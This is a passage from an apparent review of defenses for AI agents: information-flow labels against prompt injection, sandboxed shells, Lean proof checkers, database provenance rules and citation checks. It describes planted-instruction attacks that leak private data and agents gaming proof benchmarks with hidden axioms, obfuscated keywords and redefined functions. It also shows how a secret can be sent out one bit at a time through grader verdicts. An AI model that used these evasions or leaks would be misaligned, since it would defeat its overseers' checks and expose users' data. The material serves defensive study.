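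GAAP also tracks what the plan's choices reveal. In one attack from the evaluation, an attacker plants text in a file instructing the agent to call one tool if the user has diabetes and another if not. Neither call has to contain the medical record, but an observer can infer the answer from which call arrives, a leak that explicit secrecy ignores. To track it, GAAP adds the record's label to every instruction on both branches until they rejoin. If the user has not permitted a call, GAAP returns an error with the same label and continues the plan, so that the refusal doesn't reveal the record either.

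A service can also send back private data it received earlier. Suppose a week after check-in, the user asks the assistant to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the user's passport number. GAAP keeps a log of disclosures across tasks, including the earlier disclosure of this number to the airline. GAAP therefore adds "passport number" to the confirmation's label and asks the user specifically about sharing the passport number. Without the log, GAAP could ask only whether to share the confirmation, and the user would have to realize that it might contain the number.

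By default, GAAP treats anything a service has ever received as something it may return. Annotations for each service make this more precise by listing which arguments may appear in a later response. A food-ordering service, for example, may return the list of dishes but not the password. The annotations also identify the outside party that receives the data, which for an email can be the recipient's address. Stanley and colleagues report that annotating each server takes minutes, and they expect an open-source community to check the annotations. An incorrect annotation could remove a label that should have stayed, so the guarantee depends on this checking.

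GAAP also treats the model provider as an outside party. If a plan needs the model to read an intermediate result before continuing, GAAP checks whether the user permits that disclosure. It then attaches the result's labels to every call in the model's next plan, so a secret number keeps its label even if the model copies it into that plan. GAAP treats the prompt as public and doesn't protect what the user types there, so users are supposed to write "given my age" instead of stating their age.

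GAAP guarantees that the adversary learns no private data except what the user has authorized for release to a party the adversary controls. The guarantee covers confidentiality but not integrity, so a planted instruction can still change what the agent does, as long as the new actions disclose no private data without permission.

### GAAP's evaluation

Stanley and colleagues assembled 20 tasks, including food orders, medical questions and tax forms, and gave the agent 48 tools. They tried seven attacks on each task, although some attacks could affect only a tenth of the tasks. Three attacks placed text in files that the agent read, and one used a list of discount offers. The other three put malicious instructions into the user's earlier conversation with the agent. One of these told the agent to use the stored Social Security number whenever it needed a phone number.

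No attack succeeded against GAAP. An unprotected agent running the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, leaked data in at least some tasks under each of the seven attacks. Two other defenses, LLM-Judge and Conseca, each leaked under five. LLM-Judge has a second model read the whole context and approve or reject every tool call. In Conseca, an isolated model uses trusted information to write a policy that governs the agent's calls. Conseca wasn't designed to withstand the attacks through the conversation, because it relies on some of the context being trustworthy, but it also leaked under attacks through files. Stanley and colleagues didn't test CaMeL for leaks, because it would have needed the private data in the prompt and a fixed set of permissions.

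On the researchers' own tasks, GAAP completed two fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. The two agents performed about equally on AgentDojo, and GAAP did 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to change course. For both benchmarks, the researchers assumed the user approved every disclosure, so the results don't include failures that would occur if a user refused.

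The protection also requires more of the user's attention. Over 100 tasks, 80 of which were variations on the original 20, GAAP averaged 1.5 questions per task, compared with 0.2 for Conseca. Without saved permissions, GAAP would have averaged 3.8. Saved permissions reduce the number of questions when tasks repeat with the same services, so the reduction would be smaller for a user whose tasks varied more. Running AgentDojo and AgentDyn cost $80.78 with GAAP and $28.25 without protection, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. Much of the extra cost came from planning for branches that never ran.

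### Checking a program against the code around it

GAAP has its own planning language and interpreter. *Language-Based Agent Control* instead uses an existing language, Haskell, for both the agent's programs and the application that calls the agent. Its system, ELBA, gives the model a request, a list of available functions and the type that its program must have. The compiler checks the program against that type and the surrounding code. If the check fails, ELBA returns the error to the model for another attempt, and no generated program runs until it passes.

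In Haskell, a type can specify what effects a program may have as well as what kind of value it produces. If an application asks an agent for a whole number and permits no effects, the agent can write a program that calculates a factorial. A program that deletes files before returning the same number fails the type check.

A developer can define narrower permissions in the same way. Suppose an agent has to prepare a bibliography containing only records from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The function that fetches a record returns it as a `Trusted` value, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only `Trusted` values. The agent's code can sort and filter the records, but it cannot create a `Trusted` value from text that the model wrote. It also cannot use the ordinary function for writing files, because that function's type permits effects that the developer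 has not allowed.

ELBA controls access to folders in a similar way. A program needs a `Path` value to read or write a file, and it can obtain one only by starting from a folder the developer has provided. A program that tries to read a system file by giving its name directly fails the type check. If a program starts from a permitted folder and tries to move outside it, a run-time check stops it.

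An agent can still alternate between reading data and acting on it. Its program may fetch a search result and call another agent with that result in the prompt. The new agent's program goes through the same check, with the same or narrower permissions. CaMeL, by contrast, writes its program before it reads the data.

The main theoretical result is that adding agent calls doesn't weaken the guarantees of the host language. Let e be a program of type t, let traces(e) be the sequences of externally visible tool calls it can make, and let P be a property such as "every bibliography entry comes from DBLP". The theorem is that

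if every ordinary program e of type t satisfies P(traces(e)), then every program of type t with agent calls does too.

The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the program it returns and runs that program only if it passes the check. The proof allows the model to return any program, so it doesn't depend on the model behaving well. But it requires the whole application to be written in the host language and the types to express the property the developer cares about.

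ELBA uses LIO, an established Haskell library that checks information-flow labels while a program runs. When a program reads from an untrusted source, the program's label becomes more restrictive, and later actions that require trusted data fail. An agent can also delegate the reading to a subagent and receive a labeled result that the agent cannot inspect without taking on the label. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the subagent may use tools, subject to the same label checks.

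The evaluation used AgentDojo's Slack tasks and four recent models. The benchmark's planted instructions all failed against every model even without ELBA's policies, so they couldn't test the policies. The researchers therefore simulated a worse case by replacing a subagent's entire prompt with the text it received whenever that text contained an attack. Between 114 and 310 of 735 injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. The benchmark's automatic scoring had counted 29 visits to a fixed web address as successful attacks, but the researchers reviewed the visits and found that they disclosed nothing and broke no policy.

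The policies also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Under the simulated attacks, the models completed 40% to 48% of tasks with policies and 67% to 76% without them. When there were no attacks, ELBA with policies completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL, but took about three times as long in total.

The trade-off was better in a test of the bibliography example. Across 100 topics, an agent that searched the web and wrote its own entries gave incorrect authors, years or identifiers in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA made no such errors in 925. The type guarantees that each record came from DBLP, but an agent could still choose papers barely related to the topic.

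### Labels for shell commands

Type checks work when the program is in a language the checker supports. A shell command may start programs in several languages, and it is often hard to tell from the command's text what those programs will do. Flowsh, the labeled shell introduced earlier, therefore lets the command run but holds back its effects.

Kim and colleagues give the example of a request to compare a confidential project with related work on the web. One of the downloaded papers contains a planted instruction to install and run a package called acme-compare. The package would overwrite protected files and send the project's design document to the attacker. A user who sees only the command to install a comparison tool might reasonably approve it.

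Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox. Monitoring software in the operating system records which files the command opens, and a network proxy records which servers it contacts. These files and servers determine how restrictive the shell's label becomes.

Changes to files go into a temporary layer, where the command can use them but the rest of the computer can't. When the command finishes, Flowsh applies the changes if the label permits them. Otherwise, it asks the user to accept or reject all the changes together, since applying only some could leave the files inconsistent.

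Flowsh can't take back a network request, so the proxy checks each one before sending it. If the policy blocks a request, the agent can ask the user for permission and try again with a new command. Flowsh also stores labels with files, so a file created from a confidential document is still labeled confidential when the agent opens it in a later session.

Kim and colleagues make a weaker assumption than Stanley and colleagues. Kim's group trusts the model and the agent's configuration, and assumes that an attacker can tamper with some of the data the agent reads. The group's policy allows confidential data to leave if no untrusted data has influenced the command. Removing this exception would protect against a model that leaks data without outside influence, but users would have to approve more actions.

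The evaluation of Flowsh used 17 office and research tasks, 19 attacks built from those tasks, and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark. The agent used GPT-6.2 Sol and ran each task three times. In the tests with a user available, software simulated an ideal user who rejected every action influenced by an attack and approved everything else. Flowsh needed an average of 1.2 approvals per completed office task, compared with 6.7 for a permissive sandbox. On Terminal-Bench, it needed 0.4, compared with 9.7 for the sandbox. The comparison assumes that the sandbox would require approval for every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe, which is stricter than how people normally use such sandboxes.

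Flowsh completed 88.2% of office task runs and 67.8% of Terminal-Bench runs, about 8 and 10 percentage points below the permissive sandbox. Some Terminal-Bench tasks failed because they needed a program to keep running in the background, which Flowsh doesn't support.

The researchers also tested Flowsh with nobody available to approve actions, and gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the model had read a planted instruction. None of the 40 attacks on Flowsh succeeded, while all 51 attacks on the permissive sandbox did. However, Flowsh's completion rate on office tasks fell to 58.8%. It completed every run that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 runs that combined untrusted and confidential data. Office work often combines the two, so an agent with these policies would still need someone to supervise it.

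### Building a procedure on an empty database

A data analyst may want help from a hosted model without letting the model's provider see any records or results. *A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows* (Dahl, 2026) describes a system in which the model develops a procedure on an empty database. Ordinary software then runs the finished procedure on the private data without calling the model again.

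The analyst first approves a description of the database's tables and columns. The host, the local software that coordinates the process, uses this description to create a copy of the database with no rows. One model role discusses the request with the user and writes a precise version of the task. Another then tests database queries and other tools on the empty copy. Even if a query returns no records, the model can use the column names and types in the result to connect the query to the next step.

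When the model has selected the outputs that answer the task, the host works backwards to find the steps that produced them. Let R be the tool calls that produced the selected outputs. The host keeps

K = R ∪ ancestors(R),

where the ancestors are all the earlier calls whose results those calls used, directly or through other calls. It discards everything else and freezes the remaining sequence. Values such as a date range can remain adjustable, but the sequence of tool calls can't change in response to the data. Calculations that depend on the data take place inside the queries and tools.

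Dahl tested the system on a database of his own chess games. In one example, he asked for a dataset of his fast games as Black in 2024 and 2025, with the first ten half-moves, the result and some information about each opponent. The model attempted 14 tool calls on the empty database. Three failed, and one worked but contributed nothing to the final output. The host kept the other ten, which produced a file with 3,064 rows and 15 columns when run on the real database.

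The first result had unwanted quotation marks around the moves. Dahl asked a third model role to remove them. This role could edit the procedure but had no access to tools or results. It changed one of the ten calls, and the revised procedure again produced 3,064 rows. Dahl later ran the procedure for 2025 alone with four half-moves per game, which produced 1,158 rows and nine columns without another call to a model.

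Testing on an empty database doesn't catch every mistake. A query that combines two tables may look correct when both are empty but count the same game several times when they contain data. If a call fails during the private run, the host reports the error to the user but doesn't send it to the model for repair. The user can return to the development stage, but any description of the problem may disclose something about the data. Even the request to remove quotation marks revealed something about the format of the private output to the model. Dahl acknowledges that a series of such requests could let the provider infer private information, so the system doesn't satisfy noninterference over its whole period of use.

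The chess examples show that the method can work, but not how often. Dahl also didn't compare it with the simpler approach of asking a model to write a script from the same table descriptions and running that script locally.

### The wrong program with the right permissions

A program can obey every rule about data and still do something the user didn't want. Suppose GAAP's permission store lets the airline receive the user's passport number, and a planted instruction causes the model to write a plan that cancels the user's flight instead of checking the user in. GAAP allows the cancellation if it sends only data that the airline may receive. Odersky and colleagues accept a similar limit in TACIT, where hostile text may influence the agent's program as long as the program stays within its capabilities.

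One of GAAP's failures on an ordinary task shows how this can happen without an attack. The plan used a quarantined model to find the most recent email about resetting a password for a particular service. The model selected a message from the wrong sender, and the rest of the plan used that sender's address without checking it. The researchers assumed the user would approve every disclosure, so there was no refusal to stop the mistake.

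*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, makes the same distinction for capabilities. A capability determines whether an agent may request an operation on a resource, but not whether the operation belongs to the current task. The runtime therefore also checks a record of what the task may do, and allows an operation only if both the capability and the record permit it. Someone still has to describe the task accurately enough for this check to block operations that don't belong to it.

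ELBA and Flowsh can block some of these actions by requiring trusted data for consequential operations. They must therefore label which inputs are trustworthy, a step GAAP was designed to avoid. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system that protects the agent's choice of actions.

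## The case for controlling what a submission may cite or derive from

Limiting what a program can read or send doesn't establish that its result is right. Another form of artifact control limits what a finished result may rest on, such as the axioms behind a proof, the records behind a database entry or the documents behind a report. Its supporters hold that people can trust a result because of what it rests on, whoever or whatever wrote it. An auditor who can match every expense to a receipt doesn't need to trust the clerk who entered the expenses. Likewise, a sound check of a result's basis has the same outcome whether the model that wrote it was honest, had read planted instructions or had tried to cheat.

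Software can do nearly all of this checking for a formal proof, less for a database record, and least for a report in ordinary language, where someone has to judge what the words mean.

### Why a Lean file can compile without proving the theorem

Lean is a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs. A theorem's statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. Authors usually build this expression with commands called tactics, and a small program called the kernel then checks that it has the required type. A tactic can contain bugs without doing harm, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

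Lean also lets a file define its own notation, tactics and axioms, and code in the file can run while Lean compiles it. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) shows how these features can produce a file that compiles but proves nothing of interest. In one example, a file defines an innocent-looking command that declares a contradiction as an axiom. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the file then "proves" that 1 = 2. Coding agents have used workarounds of this kind on the FormalQualBench benchmark. One submission assembled the word "axiom" from "ax" and "iom", so a search of the source text would not have found it.

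Another example changes what the statement means:

```
namespace hack
def sqrt (r : ℝ) := r
end hack
open hack
theorem impossible : sqrt 4 = 4 := by rfl
```

Here `sqrt` returns its input unchanged, so the theorem is true, but a reader would mistake it for a false claim about square roots. A file can also add a theorem directly to Lean's store of accepted results with the kernel's check switched off. Even a file written in good faith may contain `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, which produces only a warning.

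*Validating a Lean Proof*, a page in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes, it recommends the tool Comparator as the "gold standard".

### How Comparator checks a proof

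Comparator comes from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. The person who wants the proof first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, the tool's documentation in Lean's package registry, Comparator then does the following:

1. It compiles the submission in a sandbox, so that any code that runs during compilation cannot tamper with the verdict.
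2. It exports the compiled result to a simpler format and reads that instead of loading the compiled file, which an attacker could have corrupted.
3. It checks that the submitted theorem has the same statement as the trusted copy, and that every definition used in the statement is also the same.
4. It lists the axioms that the proof uses, directly or through other theorems, and compares them with a list of permitted axioms.
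5. It replays the submission through the kernel from the beginning.

The usual list permits three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal when a construction treats them as the same object. `Classical.choice` selects an element from any type that has one. If S is the submission and C the trusted file, Comparator accepts S only if

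statement(S) = statement(C),
axioms(S) ⊆ {propext, Quot.sound, Classical.choice}, and
the kernel accepts S.

None of these conditions depends on the author. The first rules out the false square root. The second rules out the hidden axiom, `sorry` (which Lean records as an axiom), and proofs that rely on Lean's compiler to do a calculation instead of having the kernel check it. The third rules out theorems added without being checked by the kernel.

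The verdict still depends on the kernel, the sandbox, Comparator's own code and the libraries that the trusted file imports. Comparator can also run a second, independently written kernel, in which case a false proof would have to pass both.

Some challenges require a definition as well as a proof, and these need an extra check. Suppose a challenge requires the author to define X as "true" or "false" and then prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when X does. An author could define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this proof, so Reservoir advises having a person or another program inspect every such definition.

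### Faster checkers and what they trust

SafeVerify is an older, independent tool for the same job. It compares two compiled files, one with the trusted statement and one with the submission. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page warns that the tool doesn't protect against code that runs during compilation, so users may want to compile submissions in a sandbox first. SafeVerify also replays only the submission's own contents, not the libraries the submission imports.

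Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, runs a cloud service called AXLE with a faster checker, `verify_proof`. This checker compares statements and applies the same list of three axioms, but it doesn't replay anything through the kernel. It assumes that every theorem reached Lean's store through the normal, checked route. Xin and colleagues timed all three tools on 1,000 requests from the service's users:

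| Checker | Replay through the kernel | Protection during compilation | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Yes | Built-in sandbox | 95.7 s |
| SafeVerify | Yes, except imports | Left to the user | 10.1 s |
| `verify_proof` | No | Separate sandbox for each request | 0.97 s |

Comparator ran out of time on 62 requests and agreed with `verify_proof` on the other 938. SafeVerify disagreed with `verify_proof` on seven of 999, each time because it rejected a valid proof over the internal names of helper functions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because `verify_proof` and Comparator both rejected 880 of the 938 submissions. Only the 58 acceptances tested whether `verify_proof`, the faster tool, lets bad proofs through. The requests also came from users with little reason to attack the checker. Xin and colleagues give an example of a false theorem that `verify_proof`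 accepts and a kernel replay would reject, and they recommend adding a stricter checker for submissions from untrusted sources.

It is harder to decide whether a model in training counts as an untrusted source. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each accepted proof, needs a fast checker because a single step may produce thousands of candidate proofs. Xin and colleagues say that kernel bypasses are rarely an issue in AI-generated proofs. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, expect models trained this way to find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. They point to a bug in an older version of Lean that let a search tactic report success without a kernel-checked proof. At least three of the published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. One way to reconcile the two positions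 is to use the fast checker during training and regularly recheck a sample of accepted proofs with Comparator.

### FrontierMath Erdős and OEIS Open

Two benchmarks of open mathematical problems use these checkers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 Lean conjectures based on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. A model could prove a conjecture or its negation. One problem asks for a number known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the researchers turned it into three conjectures, one for each value, so that the models had no definition to fill in.

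Each attempt used two isolated containers without network access. The model could run any command in one, and Comparator ran in the other with a clean copy of Lean. Only the text of the submission passed between them, so a model could alter its own copy of Lean or of the statement without affecting the verdict.

With a budget of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more, including a conjecture that Erdős dated to 1931, which it disproved. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that the five results are correct, but say mathematicians have not yet fully absorbed the arguments. The case for artifact control is especially clear here because the checker established the results before people had properly understood them.

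*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used 492 less prominent conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them with a budget of $50 per conjecture. A third container separated compilation from SafeVerify, providing protection that SafeVerify lacks.

Adamczewski then rechecked all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator. The score changed only slightly, from 147 to 144. Comparator rejected previously accepted proofs of five conjectures because the Lean statements of those conjectures had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory.

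No checker can tell whether a formal statement matches the problem a mathematician had in mind. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a direct translation of an ordinary formula can change its meaning. Other translations contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 defects that software could confirm, for example with a counterexample to the theorem. The versions overlap, so these figures are not an error rate, but they show why someone has to review the trusted statement. In FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom reviewed each of the 18 automatically translated statements. OEIS Open took its statements from an earlier project without further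 review.

### Which receipts an expense may derive from

A database can apply a similar rule to new records. In *Data Flow Control*, Summers and Wu (2026) describe an agent that prepares a tax return from a table of receipts. For each receipt, the agent must add a row to an expenses table and state what percentage counts as business use. US tax law allows a business to deduct at most 50% of the cost of a meal.

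Ordinary database security can't enforce this limit. The agent needs to read every receipt, so blocking access would prevent the work. A constraint on the expenses table can't help either, because the entry that identifies a purchase as a meal is in the receipts table. Data Flow Control instead lets an administrator write rules about how output rows may derive from input rows. This one requires every expense to come from a real receipt:

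```
SOURCE REQUIRED Receipts SINK Expenses
CONSTRAINT Receipts.id = Expenses.id
ON FAIL KILL
```

The first line applies the rule to anything the agent adds to Expenses and requires at least one receipt to have contributed to it. The second line requires the expense to carry that receipt's identifier. If either condition fails, the database cancels the whole query. An agent can't satisfy the rule by typing values that match a receipt, because the row would not derive from one. A second rule checks the receipt's category and removes any meal with a business percentage above 50%. A third rule allows the release of receipt data only if each output row combines receipts from more than one user, with an exception for administrators.

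The rules rely on provenance, here a record of which input rows produced each output row. Database researchers write it as a formula. If a query combines row t₁ with rows s₁ and s₂ and adds up the results, the total has the provenance

t₁·s₁ + t₁·s₂,

where a product joins rows that the query needed together and a sum joins separate contributions. A database may reorganize the same query to run faster, which gives t₁·(s₁ + s₂). A rule that counted the symbols would find four in the first formula and three in the second. Data Flow Control therefore expands every formula into a list of products, here t₁s₁ and t₁s₂, and applies its rules to that list. The verdict then doesn't depend on how the database chose to run the query.

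Recording full provenance can make a query thousands of times slower. Passant, the software that enforces the rules, avoids this by rewriting the query to compute only what is needed to check the rules. To check that a total draws on more than one user, for example, the rewritten query counts distinct users while it adds up the receipts.

Summers and Wu measured Passant's overhead on TPC-H, a standard set of database queries, using a rule that every row satisfied. On DuckDB, one of five database systems in the study, the overhead stayed below 10% for every query but one. That query only checks whether a matching row exists, and Passant has to replace the quick check with a full join of the two tables. The average overhead across the queries was close to zero on all five systems. DAPLab, the researchers' laboratory at Columbia University, gives the example of a query that took 100 milliseconds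 without a rule and 100.11 with one.

The evidence on whether a language model could do the same job is mixed. DAPLab asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus to decide whether queries broke the meal rule, using ten queries per setting, five of which broke it. Neither model was right more than half the time, and GPT 5.5 got half right by rejecting every query. However, in a test by Summers and Wu with 1,000 updates and a simple rule about permitted changes of status, GPT-5.2 made no mistakes, though it took about 100 times as long as Passant. A model may therefore be able to enforce a rule that it can check against the text of the request, but it can't see which rows contributed to a result.

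Data Flow Control covers one query at a time. If the agent copies receipts into a temporary table and fills in the expenses from there, the second query no longer reads from Receipts. The database would refuse the expense under the rule above, but a rule without the word REQUIRED, such as the meal limit, would no longer apply. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), noted that a sequence of queries can break a policy that no single query breaks. *Environment Steering* (2026) extends the rules to an agent's other actions by having the software around the model record the agent's steps as database tables. A blocked action returns an explanation so that the agent can try again.

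The rules also can't establish that a receipt is genuine or that a lunch was related to business. The agent still judges whether the lunch was related to business when it fills in the percentage.

### Three questions about a citation

A written report has no kernel to check its reasoning, but a pipeline can still control what the report cites. The software around the model logs every document the tools retrieve and gives each one an identifier. It rejects any citation without a matching identifier, and then a person or another model compares each claim with the cited text. These steps check whether the source exists, whether the agent read it, and whether it supports the claim.

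*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines whether cited sources exist. It covers answers to 100 research questions from two deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and from eight models with ordinary web search. The researchers' software requested each cited web address and, if the page failed to load, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a failed address as out of date if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not.

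Each system hallucinated between 3.0% and 13.3% of its addresses. The combined rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents and 4.8% for the other models. But the rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's, so the comparison is weak evidence about deep research in general. The archive is also incomplete, so some of these addresses may be real pages that it never saved. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, which would be a form of artifact control, but they couldn't confirm this from outside.

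In a separate test, three models had a tool for checking web addresses. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated requests. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were broken. A pipeline that removes bad citations would not depend on the model acting on the tool's warnings.

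A working link doesn't show that the agent opened the page. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report by OpenAI's deep research agent that wrongly credited a paper on database queries to someone called Kulkarni. A Kulkarni had written a different paper on the subject, which the report didn't cite. The researchers suspect that the model remembered the name from its training data and attached it to the wrong source. A retrieval log can show whether a document reached the agent, but not which sentences the document influenced once it was in the model's context.

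In some pipelines, the model writing the report never sees the original pages. In the system examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), subagents send the writer short research notes and a numbered list of web addresses they have verified. People then check each sentence of the report against those notes without opening the pages. This can reveal whether the writer distorted a note, but not whether the note misrepresented the page.

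*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a study of agents answering biomedical research questions, found that most citation errors involved real records that did not support the claim. Only about 35 of 4,863 citations (0.7%) had invented identifiers, but 15.9% of the 4,649 citations to real records did not support the claim. A check for existence alone would have passed all of these. The judge was GLM-5.1, a language model that was also among those tested. It read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support elsewhere in a paper.

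*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a record of an agent's work should distinguish what influenced the agent from what supports its claims. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it, and an accurate source can justify a claim that the model had already learned in training. A correctly cited source can also be false. If an attacker's web page says that a product is safe, a report that repeats the claim and cites the page would pass checks for influence, support and correct citation. The pipeline would need a separate rule about which sources to trust.

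### A sound basis for a copied answer

Proof checkers, database rules and citation checks don't show whether the author had already seen the answer. If a model finds a finished proof in its context and submits it, Comparator rightly accepts it, because the theorem is true. An agent that has seen an accountant's completed return can write a query that satisfies every rule and returns the same expenses. A report writer can copy the conclusions of a leaked report and then retrieve documents that support them.

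Where a result came from matters when the result is supposed to measure what the model can do, though not to someone who only wants a true theorem or an accurate tax return. Adamczewski and Bloom could rule out copying because nobody was known to have proved or disproved any of the 68 conjectures by August 2026. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. The researchers propose leaving out any conjecture resolved before a model's training data ends, since Comparator can't distinguish a proof learned in training from a new one.

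## The case for using both controls across stages

Supporters of using both controls argue that each blocks a route the other leaves open. They add that a pipeline with more than one stage needs labels to connect the two controls.

### A derivation for one stage

The argument for a single stage is a derivation from the definition of noninterference, not a published theorem or an experimental finding. Let s be a secret. A model writes an artifact A, which depends on the model's context C, its weights W and the chance r involved in sampling its output. Running or using the artifact gives a result Y. The result depends on the artifact, on any chance r′ during the run, and on the running environment E, which includes every file and service that the artifact can read:

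A = f(C, W, r)
Y = g(A, E, r′)

Substituting the first line into the second gives

Y = g(f(C, W, r), E, r′)

Suppose that C, W and E stay the same whatever the secret is, and that the secret has no effect on chance. Nothing on the right-hand side then varies with s, so for any two secrets s₁ and s₂ and any result y,

Pr[Y = y | s₁] = Pr[Y = y | s₂]

This is noninterference for the whole stage. The same reasoning works for integrity if s stands for text that an attacker controls.

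If a designer closes only the context, E can still vary with the secret, and if only the environment is closed, C can. These are the two failures in the hidden-file example. Neither control alone guarantees noninterference, although a particular result may not leak the secret, because the model may ignore a secret in its context or the program may never open the file.

Neither control covers what the model learned in training. The context also includes the task description, and if its writer knew the answer, they may have revealed part of it there. The derivation applies only to a single result. If someone who knows the secret runs the stage many times and picks one result, that choice can depend on the secret even though no individual run did.

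Garby and colleagues' noninterference theorem covers both routes, because each step of a computation passes on the labels of the values it uses. A program in their language can also fork or clear a conversation, which lets a developer choose what a particular model call receives. One version of the theorem holds even when the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

*GIF* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much information passes through a model and argues that noninterference is too strong a target for agents. Any token in the context may slightly affect any later token, so an analysis that permits no flow either blocks too much or takes too long to compute. The derivation avoids this problem only when the secret can stay out of the context. An agent that has to read private data to do its job instead needs a policy about what information may leave.

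### What a verdict sends back

The derivation assumes that the stage runs once. In practice, an agent often gets feedback and tries again with that feedback in its context. If a grader compares the agent's output with a secret, its verdict depends on the secret, so from the second attempt on, the context may depend on the secret too.

Like a quarantined model's yes/no answer, a pass/fail verdict carries up to one bit, so 14 verdicts are enough to send back a four-digit secret (about 13.3 bits). To get a full bit from each verdict, the model has to write programs that are as likely to pass as to fail. This is easy if the programs can read the secret. Each program converts the secret to binary, then prints the correct answer if a chosen digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. For example, 4172 is 01000001001100 in 14 binary digits, so the model can reconstruct it from 14 submissions, of which four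 pass and ten fail.

A program that can read the file could print the number and pass immediately. Sending the number back through verdicts matters when the final run doesn't have the file, or when the number is useful for something else.

If the program can't read the secret, each submission is a guess. The model may need 9,999 wrong guesses to rule out all but one value, and 14 guesses have a 0.14% chance of including the right one. The first verdict carries only about 0.0015 bits on average, because failure was almost certain. Sealing the program's environment therefore greatly narrows the return path but doesn't close it.

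This protection disappears if the feedback contains more than pass or fail. If the grader reports that a number is too high or too low, a sealed program can find the secret in at most 14 guesses by halving the range each time. An error message that prints the expected value reveals the secret immediately.

One remedy is to keep the feedback from reaching the model. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes QuantHarness, in which a model turns a written request into a stock-trading strategy and tests it on historical prices. An optional loop compares variants on one period of market data. The best-performing variant then runs once on a separate final period, and the result doesn't go back to the loop. Dahl's data-isolated harness likewise returns nothing from a private run to the model unless the user describes it.

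*SPA* applies the same rule to security checks. Its planner writes one complete plan for each request, and a checker examines the plan before any tool runs. If the checker rejects the plan, the request fails and the planner gets no second attempt. If the planner could try again, it could keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it.

### Labels that travel with stored results

In a longer pipeline, what one stage hands over becomes part of the next stage's context or environment. If no stage has access to the secret, the derivation extends from each stage to the next. If one stage does read the secret, its output may contain it, and a later stage can then receive the secret in what looks like an ordinary file. The output therefore needs a label that travels with it. If the weights contain nothing protected, the rule for stage i is

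label(Yᵢ) = label(Cᵢ) ⊔ label(Eᵢ)

where ⊔ is the join of the two labels. The next stage has to include this label when it works out its own.

Many systems check each step separately. *LACUNA* notes that common tool protocols check combined tools one at a time rather than end to end.

SPA carries labels across requests that may be days apart. It saves each result as an artifact containing the value, its label and a description. The description covers the data's format, what it represents, why the agent obtained it and which request produced it. Later planners see only the description. An attacker's document can't change its notes on meaning and purpose, because the planner wrote them before any tool ran.

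In the earlier example of the Acme invoice, the agent saves the attacker's account number with an untrusted label on Monday. On Tuesday, a planner finds a description of the invoice and writes a plan that retrieves the artifact and passes the account number to the payment tool. When the checker reaches the retrieval step, it restores the untrusted label. If the payment tool requires trusted inputs, the checker rejects the plan and the agent doesn't make the payment.

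Like GAAP, the checker tracks what a plan's branches depend on. A payment made only when an untrusted email contains a certain word takes on the email's label, even if all the payment's arguments are trusted. Passing the email through a quarantined model doesn't remove the label, since the model's answer carries it too.

To test this, the researchers split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the label checks on, so descriptions were usually enough for planning. But the checks reduced completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%, much as they had on the original tasks.

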